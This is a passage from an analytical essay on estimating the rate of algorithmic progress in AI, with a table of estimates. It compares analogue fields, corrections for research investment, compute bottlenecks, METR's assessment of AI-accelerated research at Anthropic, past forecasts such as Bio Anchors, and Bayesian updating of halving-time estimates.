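Algorithms in general had the slowest raw rate of the four fields in the similarity example, with a halving time of 34 months, but after the correction they have the fastest rate in the table. Their predicted five-year reduction in compute rises from 3.4-fold to about 29 million-fold without any new evidence about algorithms. A forecaster should doubt the input figures before accepting that result.

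When research grows slowly, the estimate of r is very sensitive to errors in the growth rate. If the relevant research had grown by 14% a year instead of 7%, r would be 2 instead of 4, and the corrected halving time would double. An error of that size is plausible because most people with programming jobs don't look for better solutions to textbook problems. Forethought advises taking the estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

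The numerator is just as uncertain. The 28% improvement applies to inputs of a billion items. Sherry and Thompson report slower rates for smaller inputs, which would make r about 2.1 for a million items and 0.9 for a thousand. The corrected halving time would then be 4.5 months or 11 months, so the choice of problem size alone can move this field from the fastest in the table to nearly the slowest.

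The estimate for SAT solvers has a similar weakness, because their halving time depends on the assumed hardware trend. At the slowest halving time in the range, 53 months, the estimate of r from simple division falls from 4.2 to 1.9.

Slow-growing fields may also benefit from research that nobody counted. Solver developers, for example, got faster computers for testing and borrowed ideas from other branches of mathematics. If half of a field's improvement came from such sources, the return on its own research would be half the estimate.

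It's also uncertain whether the counted research drives progress at all. Erdil and colleagues tested this by setting λ to zero, which removes any effect of research input, and checking whether the model fit the data worse. For US productivity from 1948 to 2014, they couldn't rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13). Productivity and the number of researchers rose closely together, with a correlation of 0.97. As a result, the 67 years of data gave only about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations would.

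Chess does better on this test. The model with research input fitted significantly better than the one without it (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the record, the one with research input also predicted the remaining 20% slightly better. But Stockfish's developers may have run more tests because the program was improving quickly, which would make the effect of testing look larger than it was. The solvers, image recognition and reinforcement learning each have only one average rate, so the two models cannot be compared in those cases.

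### Counting the same research in different ways

Language models show how much depends on what a forecaster counts. Using papers on language processing, Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is 1.9. They also tried using OpenAI's own staff and compute. They weighted compute by its share of research spending, about two thirds, which gives the following growth in research input:

g(I) = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

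Algorithmic progress is estimated at about 1.1 log points a year, so this measure gives an r of 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96, half the estimate based on papers.

Both measures miss spillovers, the benefits a field gets from research done elsewhere. Counting language papers leaves out image recognition research, which produced the residual connections that language models use. Counting OpenAI's staff and spending leaves out the academic research its employees read. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than companies' have, so including them would lower the growth of the input and raise r.

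Erdil and colleagues use chess to illustrate the general problem. A forecaster could count only the people working on the leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Neither count is clearly right, and they give different values of r.

A forecaster therefore has to use the same measure of research to estimate r and to project future research. Quick applications of the correction tend to mix measures, as the table does by multiplying returns per author, paper or programmer by the growth in staff at AI laboratories. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure, an r of 0.8 gives a halving time of 50 months instead of 12, and an r of 4 gives 10 months instead of 2.4.

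Using language models' own r would avoid borrowing a ratio from another field, but it makes the argument circular. If r is past progress divided by past growth in research, then multiplying it by the same growth returns past progress:

(g / g(I)) × g(I) = g

The table corrects the halving time for language models from the measured 8 months to 5.1 only because it mixes two units, papers and staff. With matching units, the corrected figure would still be 8 months.

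### What happens if investment slows

The correction is more useful for a forecaster who expects investment to change. Suppose the compute language models need for a fixed result has been halving every 8 months while research staff grew by 0.86 log points a year. These figures imply an r of 1.2. For simplicity, we assume that λ is 1, which means researchers never duplicate each other's work.

If staff keeps growing at that rate for five years, cumulative research increases 74-fold, or 6.2 doublings. Efficiency then doubles 6.2 × 1.2 ≈ 7.5 times, a gain of about 180-fold. As expected, this matches a steady 8-month halving time.

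If laboratories instead keep their staff at today's level, progress slows sharply. Staff has grown so fast that all the research done so far amounts to only 1.2 years of work at the current level. Five more years at that level would increase cumulative research 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings, and improve efficiency only 7.5-fold. By the end, the halving time would have lengthened from 8 months to 42.

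That is close to the 40 months for integer programming since 2001, though the match is partly luck. A slow raw analogue may therefore be a reasonable guide if investment levels off, even if it is a poor one while investment keeps growing. Anyone who projects the 8-month rate forward assumes, usually without saying so, that laboratories will keep more than doubling their research every year.

### Compute as a limit on research

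Counting staff leaves out the computers they use to test ideas. If people and compute are good substitutes, a laboratory with more researchers can plan its experiments more carefully and manage with the same computers. If they are complements, the extra researchers soon have to wait for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means that compute and labor are substitutes, and a value of zero means that research needs them in fixed proportions.

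Their first estimate, based on the total compute used for research, was 2.58, which implies that compute and people are strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that compute and people are almost perfect complements.

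The results differ because the price of a single calculation fell relative to wages, while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This means they were switching to an input that had become cheaper if compute is priced per calculation, but paying more for an input they couldn't do without if it is priced per full-sized experiment.

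The second estimate relies on the very rough assumption that every laboratory's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from one news report about OpenAI's compute in 2024. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of full-sized experiments never changes in their data. If that were true, and experiments alone limited research, effective research input would not have grown, and no finite r could explain a decade of steady progress.

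Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, a Cobb-Douglas function in which effective research input is proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is compute and L is labour. If compute stops growing, each doubling of labour adds only a third of a doubling to research input. The effective return on labour is then a third of r, which lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 0.6 for language models and from 1.3 to 0.4 for image recognition.

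The same function gives a forecast of the halving time if compute stops growing. With an r of 0.96, and with both compute and staff growing at OpenAI's recent rates, the halving time is 7.6 months. If only staff keeps growing, research input grows by 0.28 log points a year instead of 1.15, and the halving time eventually settles at about 31 months.

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, think researchers could work around much of this limit. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and work on fine-tuning or prompting needs little compute. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson still lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 if hardware stays fixed.

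Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of full-sized experiments, because the largest models use the same algorithms and grow accordingly. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Scale-dependent improvements support the pessimists' view, since a method that helps only in large models may look worthless in small ones. However, if the benefit grows smoothly with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, researchers can extrapolate the trend from a series of small runs.

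### Limits on working in parallel

Adding researchers also helps less when they all work at the same time. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39, so doubling testing raises the pace of progress by only 31% at first.

Their estimates for other fields are hard to believe. The central value of λ is 1.4 for image recognition and 2.1 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. The 90% interval for image recognition runs from 0.3 to 6, so the data hardly constrain λ, even though they narrow the estimate of r.

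The Jones model also predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. In practice, experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. While research grows steadily, r already accounts for duplicated work, so a forecaster can ignore λ. But λ matters if the amount of research suddenly jumps, as it could if AI systems took over much of the work.

### AI systems that do research

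In earlier fields, people did nearly all the research, but frontier AI systems now help develop their successors. Staff counts don't include this contribution, so a forecast based on them could underestimate the pace of progress even if its value of r is correct.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback and lists shortages that could weaken it. AI agents may be able to do only some research tasks, leaving the rest to a limited number of people. Laboratories could also run short of compute to run experiments, operate the agents or train new models.

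The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

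The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

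*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

These figures measure gains in capability, not the compute needed for a fixed result. A rough conversion is possible if index scores rise in proportion to the log of effective compute. Training compute that grows 4-fold a year adds 1.39 log points, and an 8-month halving time adds 1.04, for a total of 2.43. Doubling that total without faster growth in compute would require 3.47 log points from algorithmic progress, a halving time of 2.4 months. The 1.4-fold figure would imply 4.1 months. The starting rates are industry averages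 that may not fit Anthropic, but the calculation shows that a modest acceleration in capability can require a large one in algorithms.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may not have accelerated as much.

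Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

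Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. She concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Earlier the same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

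Surveys of researchers add little to this evidence. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions had been hard to get in earlier studies.

### Whether the acceleration would last

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The outcome could be less dramatic under the Jones model, in which a one-time doubling of research input speeds up progress at first but also brings researchers to harder problems sooner. With r at 1.2, λ at 1 and staff growing at 0.86 log points a year, nearly three quarters of the extra speed disappears within a year, so the acceleration lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

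It is also hard to infer from the speed-up how much AI has added to research input. Doubling the pace takes twice the research input if λ is 1, but almost six times as much if λ is 0.39, as for Stockfish. METR's finding is compatible with either value.

Tadepalli notes that OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: A view inside OpenAI* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), have reported that using AI sped up their internal research. But each developer publishes different statistics, and he finds it unclear whether these are the ones that matter most for forecasting.

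Even a reliable count of the tasks agents complete wouldn't measure the rate of research progress, because longer projects may depend on work agents can't do. If agents instantly completed half the work in every project, people would still have to do the other half, so research would move at most twice as fast. To convert that count into a halving time, a forecaster would have to know what share of the whole research process the completed tasks represent.

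Anthropic has collected data that could help answer that question. According to Tadepalli, it has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company publishes only the overall shares, so outside forecasters can't yet use the data to add AI's work to their counts of research input.

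## Testing the forecasts against measurements of language models

Depending on the method, the analogue domains suggest a halving time for frontier AI of about 5 months to more than 3 years. Some forecasters relied on these domains years ago, so we can compare their predictions with what happened. Researchers have also begun to measure models released since 2023, which the 8-month estimate for language models doesn't cover.

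### What Grace's fields implied in 2013

A forecaster who applied the 24-to-48-month halving times from Grace's survey to language models in 2013 would have expected the compute needed for a fixed result to fall between 6-fold and 32-fold in ten years. Researchers later measured a halving time of 8 months, which amounts to a fall of about 33,000-fold over the same period. Even a forecast based on integer programming, the fastest field in the survey, would have predicted a fall of only about 1,000-fold.

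This comparison is a little unfair to the survey because the 8-month figure partly depends on the growth of training runs. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency at a fixed scale of about 10¹⁸ FLOP improved 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, a halving time of 18 months. (Forethought got 13 months from the same 155-fold total by spreading it over 2017 to 2025.) At Gundlach's rate, the ten-year reduction is about 100-fold, which falls between Grace's overall range and her fastest field. Her survey therefore predicted progress tolerably well for small models of a fixed size, but very poorly for models that kept growing.

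### Cotra's estimate and its revision

Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform society, known as Bio Anchors, used the same kind of evidence. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reproduces her section on algorithmic progress. She started from two halving times in Hernandez and Brown's paper, 16 months for image recognition and 13 months for integer programming. For Grace's survey, she relied on another researcher's judgment that the fields it covered implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

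She then lengthened the halving time for two reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on the benchmarks in these studies, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure the compute it needed, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly. Such a model might also need advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Her final figure was about 30% a year, or a halving time of roughly 30 months. The essay compares this with a measured rate of 200% a year, a halving time of about 8 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall 4-fold at her rate and about 180-fold at the measured one.

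Her reliance on AlexNet, an easy target by 2020, accounts for only about half of the error, though the essay treats it as the main cause. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the measured 8 months to the 16 months found for image recognition is about as large as the step from 16 to her forecast of 30, which came from her own adjustment. Using the image recognition figure unchanged would have given a better forecast.

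Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of her model, and that some readers might prefer to adjust in the other direction. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom the essay quotes, criticised the model for treating such inputs as single numbers instead of distributions. A log standard deviation of 1.0 around her 30 months would have given a 9% chance of a halving time of 8 months or less.

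The error had large consequences. Davidson's later version of the model, which used similar inputs, gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. According to the essay, John Crox replaced those inputs in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements of compute growth and algorithmic progress, and the median moved to 2030.

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from around 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough to transform society, and that a model might learn to do this from short tasks, which need less training compute. She ranked these reasons highest. A reader asked in the comments whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since he had heard that it now doubled every year. Her new date is not much evidence of her view on that question, because her main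 reasons would bring the date forward even if algorithms improved no faster.

The 8-month estimate mostly covers years before Cotra's report. Language models had already been improving at roughly that pace, but nobody had measured it, and the fields she used as anchors suggested slower progress. Testing a forecast of later progress requires data on newer models.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly it became cheaper to run a model that reaches a given benchmark score. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Their largest sample covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

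log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is ln(y / (1 − y)) for a score y between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a fixed score.

Open-weight models help separate algorithmic progress from changes in profit margins. Any company can download and host them, so competition should keep prices close to costs. Among open models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a fixed GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the fall in hardware costs leaves a 3.22-fold annual fall (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), or a halving time of 7.1 months (4.4 to 19). A competition mathematics test gave almost the same figure, 3.28-fold.

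The result depends heavily on the choice of models. The 3.22-fold figure uses 35 prices. With all 72 prices for open models, the same method gives 0.85-fold, meaning that, adjusted for hardware, a fixed score became slightly more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers aimed for speed or for abilities the test doesn't measure. That is plausible, but keeping only models that improved on their predecessors also builds some progress into the sample. The pace also varied with the score. Before the hardware adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

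The hardware adjustment is a smaller problem. The paper divides by 1.43 because it treats hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, but the source it cites is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies dividing by 1.3. That would make the algorithmic figure about 3.5-fold.

Prices measure the cost of running a model, not of training it. A developer can lower the running cost by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices can therefore fall while the training compute for a given ability stays the same or rises.

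### A common scale for benchmarks

To follow progress for longer than any one benchmark allows, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve σ:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. If many models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can estimate all three.

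To convert capability gains into efficiency gains, they assumed that capability is C = k ln F + q, where F is training compute and q (b in the paper) is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year, a halving time of 4.7 months. The factor was 9 when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

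The estimate is especially vulnerable to errors in k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Two give estimates of 4-fold and 5-fold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the researchers could not explain why. Across the three families, the full range is from no progress to 50-fold a year. The method also assumes that algorithmic savings don't depend on scale.

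On the same scale, progress appears to have sped up. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, which would contribute 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units a year in both periods. Better algorithms and data would then account for the remaining 0.08 units a year before April 2024 and 0.42 afterwards, equivalent to 1.6-fold and 12-fold annual growth in training compute.

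Neither figure is very reliable. A rate of 1.6-fold is well below other estimates for the earlier period, so the value used for k or for the growth in compute is probably somewhat wrong. Reasoning models also gain part of their ability by using more compute when they answer, and this calculation counts that gain as software progress. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. But newer data support a lasting change. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard shows its capability index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The dashboard has no separate rate for software efficiency.

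### Catching up with earlier models

Aaron Scher of MIRI produced the fastest of the recent estimates. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls almost 60-fold a year, halving every 2 months. The median slope implies a 16-fold fall a year, halving every 3 months. He calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved.

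One critic objected that inefficient models drove the result. Developers had trained Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 with huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that his original claim was wrong, but said that it was a reason for caution that removing so few models had changed the average so much.

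His other objections are harder to answer. The separate slopes range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only two or three models. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. But the critic himself forecast that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, although he thought this would overstate true catch-up progress. Scher disagrees with him much more about the method than about the number, and forecasts 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

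*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* shows how much the choice of models affects such estimates. It finds a 7.5-fold gain from progress shared across the industry between two periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, which is about 3.5-fold a year, or a halving time of 7 months. But the least compute a major developer used to reach a fixed low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years, or nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. The 7.5-fold gain is an average over models, while the larger figures track the most efficient model, as Scher's method does.

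For frontier models, by contrast, the paper attributes 80–90% of performance to the amount of training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, the limits they fitted to earlier generations of models still described later ones, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. If efficiency were improving 16-fold a year on every task, the four stable limits should have risen too, unless scores on those tasks were already close to their ceiling.

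### Training races at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, avoids the problem of unknown training compute. Entrants train a model the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed prediction error as quickly as they can on eight identical chips. Every record comes with its code and training logs.

Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each record and compared them with the original GPT-2. From 2019 to 2026, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, a halving time of 17 months. Nearly all the gains in speed since 2024 came from needing fewer operations, and better use of the chips added about 10%.

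The contest fixes the training data, so this figure leaves out progress in data. Adding a rough allowance for that progress raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling every 10 to 11 months. Much of the allowance depends on uncertain information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and on a single benchmark that the newer data may suit.

The speedrun probably understates progress at the frontier because its model is too small to show savings that appear only at larger scales. But some winning tricks work only at that size, and years of competition on one target encourage over-fitting, both of which push the estimate up. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain, while Gundlach's earlier experiments with historical methods predict a 2.9-fold gain.

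### Ho's best guess

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI covers most of these approaches. Published estimates vary very widely, but his best guess for algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess covers all training compute, including post-training, and he says it might change from day to day.

Ho's strongest reason for believing in fast progress is that different methods give similar estimates, of several-fold a year. But the methods share some weaknesses. Ho's earlier work assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho also notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between two broadly similar designs. He thinks better data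 and scale-dependent improvements could explain much of the gap, but isn't sure their effects are large enough.

Some widely read reports repeat estimates from earlier studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range of 2-fold to 6-fold from a 2024 study, and the 6-fold figure for modern models in *From AGI to ASI* also comes from earlier work. Counting these figures as new measurements would give the original studies extra weight.

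In the table, a star marks a rate or halving time converted from a figure in another form.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Halving time | Range of yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | Training a small model, fixed data | 1.6× | 17 months* | None |
| Gundlach, speedrun with data | Training a small model | 2.2× | 10–11 months* | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running a model, fixed GPQA score | 3.2× | 7.1 months* | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
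| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Shared progress in training | 3.5×* | 7 months* | None |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | Training, fixed capability | 6× | 4.7 months* | 1–50× |
| Ho's review | Training, judgment from many studies | 10× | 3.6 months* | 2–50× (80%) |
| MIRI, catch-up | Least training compute for a known ability | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2–200× (80%, Scher's forecast) |

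### Updating the wide prior

A forecaster who starts with the wide prior can use one of these measurements to narrow it. The prior gives the rate of progress a median of 0.69 a year and a log standard deviation of 1.0. The price study gives a rate of ln 3.22 ≈ 1.17, with a log standard deviation of about 0.45. If both have log-normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

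precision of the prior = 1 / 1.0² = 1

precision of the measurement = 1 / 0.45² ≈ 4.94

The analogues therefore keep a share of 1 / 5.94 ≈ 0.17, or about a sixth. The combined estimate is:

ln g = 0.17 × ln 0.69 + 0.83 × ln 1.17 ≈ 0.07

This gives a rate of 1.07 a year, which is 2.9-fold a year, or a halving time of 7.8 months. The log standard deviation falls to √(1/5.94) ≈ 0.41. The 90% interval for the halving time narrows from 2.3 to 62 months to between 4 and 15 months, and the chance of a halving time longer than two years falls from 24% to 0.3%.

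That last figure implies too much certainty. The price study's interval is symmetric in the rate rather than its logarithm, so the log-normal version gives slow progress too little probability. The figure of 0.45 also covers only the statistical error in one regression, and leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the difference between running a model and training one. If the measurement's true log standard deviation is s, the analogues' share of the weight is s² / (s² + 1), which rises quickly as s grows.

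| Log standard deviation of the measurement | Share kept by the analogues | Combined yearly factor | Halving time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 17% | 2.9× | 7.8 months | 4–15 months |
| 0.7 | 33% | 2.7× | 8.5 months | 3.3–22 months |
| 1.0 | 50% | 2.5× | 9.3 months | 2.9–30 months |
| 1.5 | 69% | 2.3× | 10.2 months | 2.6–40 months |

If the step from inference to training adds an independent error with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation becomes √(0.45² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.67, and the analogues receive nearly a third of the weight. The central estimate hardly changes, because the prior and the measurement were not far apart, but the slow end of the interval moves from 15 months to about 21.

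Adding Ho's best guess in the same way gives a doubtful result. His interval corresponds to a rate of 2.3 with a log standard deviation of about 0.68. Multiplying this into the result above gives 3.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1-fold to 10-fold. This estimate is more precise than either input, yet it implies only about a 6% chance that the rate reaches or exceeds Ho's own central estimate.

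Multiplying the wide prior by Ho's interval is wrong because Bayes' rule requires the probability of new data at each possible rate, and Ho's interval is a conclusion that already combines his starting beliefs with many studies. Some of those studies, on image recognition and older language models, also helped shape the wide prior. Multiplying would therefore count them twice and treat Ho's starting beliefs as data.

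A forecaster can instead treat Ho's judgment as a rival forecast and mix it with the updated prior. The updated prior gives a 16% chance of progress faster than 5-fold a year, and Ho's interval implies about 70%. An equal mixture gives 43% and still shows that the two forecasts disagree. The forecaster could also update separately on each study Ho reviewed, allowing for the models and benchmarks the studies share.

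### Which methods fit the measurements

Solvers and chess programs each give poor forecasts when used alone, because their recent halving times of 24 to 72 months are longer than every central estimate in the table of measurements. Image recognition gives a much better one, with a halving time of 9 months, but the other published figure for that field, 16 months, matches only the speedrun. A forecast based on a single field could therefore have been good or very bad.

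Similarity weighting gave a forecast of 7.8 months, close to the price study and to the estimate of shared progress in training. This agreement is partly circular, because older language models had half the weight. Dropping them and keeping the other weights in proportion still gives 7.7 months, but that result depends on translation, whose rate is fast and poorly measured. Dropping translation too raises the forecast to 12 months.

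The wide prior's 90% interval contains every central estimate except the 60-fold one, though few estimates were likely to fall outside such a wide interval. Most of the estimates imply faster progress than the prior's 12-month median, which suggests that the median was too slow. The prior's main advantage is that a forecaster can update it, whereas someone committed to a 40-month halving time has no rule for how far to move when a measurement gives 7 months.

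Correcting for investment gave an average of 5.5 months, which is between the price study's figure and Ho's guess. But the estimates for individual fields ranged from 2.4 to 12 months, and the calculation mixed different measures of research. Steady growth in staff also predicts a steady pace of progress, so it cannot explain a speed-up in 2024. Reasoning models or AI's growing role in research might explain one.

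The measurements can't yet show whether correcting for investment or weighting by similarity gives the better forecast. The price study's interval includes both methods' forecasts, 5.5 and 7.8 months, and it would take about seven independent studies of the same precision to separate them by two standard errors. The choice between 3-fold and 16-fold a year depends less on better data than on whether the forecaster wants to predict the cost of running a model, the average efficiency of training, or the least compute needed to copy an existing ability.

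Nearly all these measurements also come from years when training compute was growing about 5-fold a year, so they can't show whether the slower fields would become better guides if that growth stopped. The speedrun comes closest to such a test because it holds model size fixed. Its 17-month halving time is almost the same as the one Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.
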